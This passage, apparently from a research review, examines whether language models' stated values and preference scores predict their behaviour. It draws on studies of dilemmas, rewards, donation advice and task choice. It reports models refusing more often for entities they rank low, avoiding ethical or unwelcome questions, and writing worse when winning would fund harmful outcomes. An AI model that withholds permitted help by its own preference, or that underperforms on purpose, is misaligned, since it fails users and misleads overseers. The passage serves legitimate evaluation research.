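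Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's own abstract ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. If a model had been overlooking its stated priorities, this reminder should have brought its choices closer to them. A few small models improved modestly, but many models got worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. The researchers suggest that the list may interfere with the model's existing habits. An earlier study they cite found gains of about 23% with three values and 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long to follow.

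### Answers without listed options

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict free-text answers. They asked questions without listing options and counted how often the model chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility. This rate rose with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models tested.

How good that match rate is depends on the number of possible outcomes and how close their utilities are. Random guessing would succeed half the time with two outcomes and a tenth of the time with ten. If the model prefers the better of two outcomes in 60% of ordinary choices, even utilities that describe it exactly would match its free-text choice only 60% of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare the match rate with the rate the utilities imply than with 100%. The result shows that the utilities have some predictive value outside forced choices, but in a large share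 of answers the model did not choose its top-scoring outcome.

Longer answers are a harder case because they can present both sides. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small open models, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each offering two possible actions with a set of values attached to each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is linked to honesty and courage, and keeping it secret to privacy and independence.

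For the short answers, the model picked an action. The researchers scored 301 values with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

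The scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and assistant training modestly improved the match. Even among long answers, rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from 5. Answers of different lengths generally agreed less on 63 survey questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas.

Some of the mismatch must come from measurement error. An unreliable score cannot correlate highly with anything, and the usual formula for the effect is

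$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect underlying match would appear as a correlation of 0.55. Nair and Wang checked the long answers by sampling ten for each dilemma, and found that one model, OLMo 7B, was inconsistent even between repeats. Its weak correlation between short and long answers is therefore hard to interpret.

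The two scores also measure different things. Despite the instruction, a model may open with the most familiar argument instead of the weightiest one, as a writer might. Haonan Huang's free-text prompt, by contrast, required a single decision. That difference, along with the age and size of Nair and Wang's models, could explain much of the gap between Huang's median correlation of 0.87 and the weak correlations here.

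Nair and Wang used a single prompt for the short answers instead of pooling over balanced forms, so a bias toward the first action, for example, could have distorted the value scores. Pooling might raise the correlation, but it would not remove the differences between lengths, because asking for five arguments and asking for twenty are both normal requests.

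## Do pooled scores predict what models do?

Personality psychology has a precedent for predicting behavior from averages. How friendly someone is on one occasion is a poor guide to how friendly they will be on another. In 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein found that behavior was easier to predict when it was averaged over occasions. *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, a meta-analysis, attributes such gains to random errors canceling out. It cites evidence that averaged measures were better than single ones at predicting which dogs would qualify for military work.

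Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. Suppose every observation measures the same tendency with a reliability of 0.2. The formula for correlations between unreliable scores then gives these results.

| Used for the prediction | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | One other act | 0.20 |
| Average of 20 observations | One other act | 0.41 |
| Average of 20 observations | Average of 20 other acts | 0.83 |

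The middle figure could not exceed 0.45 ($\sqrt{0.2}$) even with unlimited observations, because most of the variation in a single act is specific to the occasion. Pooled scores might likewise predict which dilemmas most often lead a model to advise reporting an error, but predict its next reply poorly.

Epstein's result also concerns averages over occasions, whereas a pooled score averages over ways of asking. A model can answer twenty paraphrases of the nurse's question without ever having an error to report. The score's specificity matters too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* says that broad personality traits predict specific behaviors only weakly, even in people, while questions about someone's intention to do a specific thing predict human behavior substantially better. A score for reporting errors should therefore predict reporting better than a general honesty score.

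### Comparing models with one another

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's values could give early warning of harmful behavior. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas for an AI system. In one, an AI learns that another AI is overstating the results of an experimental drug, and has to choose between telling the truth and protecting sick children. Each action a model chooses counts as a vote for the values behind it. The researchers scored 16 values for each model by converting these votes into Elo ratings, which were devised for ranking chess players.

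They then compared the ratings of 28 models with their published scores on HarmBench, which measures how well models resist requests for help with things like cybercrime and bioweapons. A higher score means a safer model. Models that gave more priority to privacy (a correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) tended to score higher. Models that gave more priority to care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) or sustainability (−0.55) tended to score lower.

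These six correlations were significant at the 5% level, but the researchers tested 16 and report no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about 0.8 significant results on average, fewer than the six found. By the usual approximation, a strict (Bonferroni) correction leaves only sustainability significant. A looser correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, leaves sustainability, privacy, learning and care.

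Even these calculations overstate the evidence. The ratings come from votes between values, so a high rating for privacy pushes other ratings down and the six results are not independent. The 28 models are not independent either, since they include three sizes of GPT-4.1 and several versions of Gemini.

A larger problem is that a correlation across models doesn't show that a value guides any one of them. Suppose three models get light, moderate and heavy safety training. Heavier training makes them give privacy higher priority in the dilemmas and also refuse more harmful requests: 20%, 50% and 80%. Across the three models, the priority of privacy predicts refusal perfectly. Yet each model might refuse requests that invade someone's privacy no more often than other harmful requests, in which case its concern for privacy would explain none of its refusals.

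*Less Is More*, an article about research methods in psychology, similarly says that a group's average predicts a person's performance only "in a probabilistic way". The 28 models include clear exceptions to the overall pattern. Mistral Small 3 and GPT-4.1 have similar privacy ratings (1104 and 1112), but their HarmBench scores are 45.2 and 91.7.

The prompt could also have contributed to the correlations, because "Action 1" always meant doing what the dilemma proposed and "Action 2" always meant not doing it. A model that favored the label "Action 2", or favored inaction, would raise the ratings of values that usually support restraint. A preference for inaction could also help it resist harmful requests.

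To test whether a value guides a particular model, researchers have to compare that model's behavior across situations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* and point out that Chiu and colleagues' correlation with HarmBench does not. The following experiments on rewards also compare situations within each model.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

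In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models using the method from *Utility Engineering*, presenting each pair of options in both orders. The outcomes were government policies and saving various numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, country or species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and within each group they almost always rose with the number saved.

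Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries for the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

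Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the entry with the first-named feature won.

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| High-ranked reward or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6 | 45.7–51.4 |
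| Direct appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Offering models a preferred outcome did no better than chance at improving quality, with no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Direct appeals to effort reliably improved quality in 25 of them. The appeals also made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked reward made them less than two words longer than a low-ranked one did. Letting the models reason first did not help on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

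The appeals show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it, but the rewards may still have a small effect. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked rewards. If the true win rate were 53.6%, the top of the interval, the high-ranked reward would win about 25 of every 100 comparisons and lose about 21, with the rest tied.

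The size of the gap in utility made no reliable difference either. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. If the rewards had been too similar, the effect should have been clearer at the widest gaps.

### Values and incentives

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of incentives, or of effects on behavior in other contexts. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. A preferred outcome can fail to motivate better work for several reasons. An agent that works for rewards makes an extra effort only if

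$$\Delta p \times u > c,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, $u$ is the value of the reward, and $c$ is the cost of the effort. If the model treats the competition as fictional, $\Delta p$ is effectively zero whatever its values are. The prompts also told it to focus solely on the task, which may have encouraged it to disregard the sponsor.

The fitted utilities don't show whether $u$ is large enough, because they measure outcomes only relative to one another. A model can rank saving 60 people far above saving one jellyfish, but this doesn't show how either outcome compares with the effort of writing a better essay. A researcher could measure that trade-off by offering the model a choice between a short task that funds a small benefit and a long task that funds a larger one.

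The formula may not describe the models at all. Companies train them to do what users ask, so their effort may depend on the instructions, without any weighing of rewards. This would explain why appeals to effort worked when rewards did not. The models could still have values, just as a conscientious translator can care about famine relief and still translate just as carefully when the fee goes to an opera house.

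The models wrote worse, however, when success would fund harmful outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before the comparison, so outright refusals should not explain the drop. The stated consequence of winning can therefore affect quality, at least when training has probably taught models to avoid that consequence. By contrast, many low-ranked rewards were small benefits, such as saving one cockroach, and gave the models little reason to do worse. The policies were a harder test, since the low-ranked ones included a national abortion ban and wider use of the death penalty, but quality still did not rise reliably with the gap in utility.

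*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a contrary result. When a long task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Rewards may affect persistence even when they don't affect writing quality, because a model has repeated chances to stop during a long task.

The experiment on rewards is only an indirect test of whether moral verdicts predict behavior. A high pooled score for "report" is supposed to indicate that the model would advise a nurse to report an error, or would report one itself if it managed the ward's records. It does not imply that the model would write a better essay to earn money for patient safety. The null result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues through any available task, but it does not settle whether a model's verdicts predict its choices in the situations they concern.

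### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues tested behavior closer to the original question. They showed five unnamed leading models pairs drawn from 72 entities that could receive donations and asked which of the two had "the most positive impact on the world". In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of the two to donate to.

Within each model, the two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 of the entities, the amounts correlated with the model's preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. These correlations compare entities within one model, so a difference in training between companies cannot produce them.

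However, the questions were very similar. A person who thinks one charity does more good than another will usually recommend donating to it, and the prompt for dividing the $100,000 asked the model to give more to the "more useful" entities. The correlations therefore resemble the agreement between answer formats found in earlier studies. They are still evidence about behavior, because much of what models do is give advice. A pooled score that predicted equally well what a model tells real nurses would be useful even if it predicted nothing else.

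A user might not get the advice so easily, because the researchers took steps to reduce refusals. They started each reply with a statement of compliance, or told the model to start with one, and retried up to 100 times if they got no valid answer. They then repeated the donation questions without these statements and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

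A model might refuse in order to avoid controversy rather than out of dislike, since low-ranked entities could also be more controversial. The models' stated reasons give this explanation some support. In three of the five models, appeals to neutrality made up 27% to 30% of refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of entities but only 1% to 2% for the highest-ranked quarter, where the models nearly always said that the choice was personal. Either way, a survey that discards refusals would miss a large part of how a model treats the entities it ranks low.

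The models' accuracy on other tasks depended much less on their preferences. In one experiment, the user asked for help with a yes/no question about a short passage and promised to donate the prize for a correct answer to one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when the prize would go to entities they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. Model C showed the clearest relationship, with a correlation of 0.64 between preference and accuracy, but its accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%.

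Model C's preferences predict its average accuracy much better than its individual answers. Averaging each entity's accuracy over 9,427 questions removes nearly all the noise and leaves a clear relationship with preference. On a single question, however, changing from the least preferred entity to the most preferred raises the chance of a correct answer by only about 0.6 percentage points. Across single answers for those two entities, the correlation between preference and correctness would be about 0.01.

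Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required searching the web or solving security puzzles. They tested only the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities for each model and warn that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most preference surveys, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one in the same reply. In one experiment, the model might choose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40. In another, it picked one of two questions to answer, mostly taken from the website Quora. In the last, it chose between two pieces of professional work, and the researchers cut its output short without warning it.

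The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference grew with the models' general capability. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker might not want to hear. With other features equal, they would choose such a question over one without that problem only about 14% of the time.

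Given a choice of questions, all 20 models tended to avoid those that asked for an ethical judgment and preferred to explain a concept or solve a practical problem. Moral surveys don't give models that choice. Outside a survey, a model with this tendency may give a nurse practical advice and never state the verdict that the survey recorded.

Position bias remained when the models' choices had consequences, so a model can act on this bias as well as express it in a survey. When choosing between pieces of professional work that were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favored the first with odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the second with odds of about 40 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and subtracted the estimated bias from their scores. The corrected scores describe the tasks better, but when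 the order is known, they predict the model's actual choice less well than scores that include the bias.

The experiment shows which tasks the models chose when they had to do the work, but it does not test whether a separate survey would have predicted those choices. Each model also stated its choice on the first line of its reply, so in doing the chosen task it was partly continuing what it had already written. A stricter test would estimate preferences in one set of conversations and observe which tasks the models do in another.

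*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions, then used them to predict outcomes in games about money and the environment. It looked only at the final round, when a player no longer needs to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Their errors on the partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model. A score can therefore predict one aspect of a model's behavior better than another, even within the same game.

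### Would a single prompt have predicted as well?

None of the four main studies compares a score pooled over prompt variants with a score from a single prompt. They all average over many questions but vary the form of each question very little.

| Study | What the score averages over | Wordings | Order of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 3,000 dilemmas | One | Fixed |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Pairs of outcomes | One | Both |
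| Slama and colleagues | Pairs of entities, five times each | One | Both, in a ratio of three to two |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of tasks | One per experiment | Random, with the bias subtracted |

Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using five wordings and both orders. The resulting rankings correlated at −0.12 and −0.32 with the models' choices in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers did not compare these stated rankings with HarmBench, so the rankings do not show whether pooling improves the prediction of behavior.

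The likely benefit depends on how reliable a single prompt is. If averaging four prompts raised the reliability from 0.65 to 0.88, as in the calculation from Li and Ni's results, and the remaining errors were independent of the behavior, a correlation of 0.40 with behavior would rise to

$$0.40 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.88}{0.65}} = 0.47.$$

A study would need roughly 350 dilemmas to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the reliability of a single prompt were 0.3, averaging ten prompts would have a larger effect, raising a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.41.

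A fair test would compute both scores from the same number of answers, for example 100 repeats of one prompt against five repeats each of 20 variants. Otherwise the pooled score could predict behavior better simply because it has less sampling noise. The researcher would also need to observe the behavior separately, perhaps by giving the model control of a simulated hospital's records and counting how often it files a report.

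Pooling could make predictions worse, because a bias that distorts a survey may also affect what the model does. In the original nurse example, the pooled score for reporting was 0.65, but the model favored reporting with probability 0.55 when asked whether it preferred silence. If nurses usually ask whether they can keep quiet, the prompt closest to their wording may predict the advice they receive better than the pooled score does.
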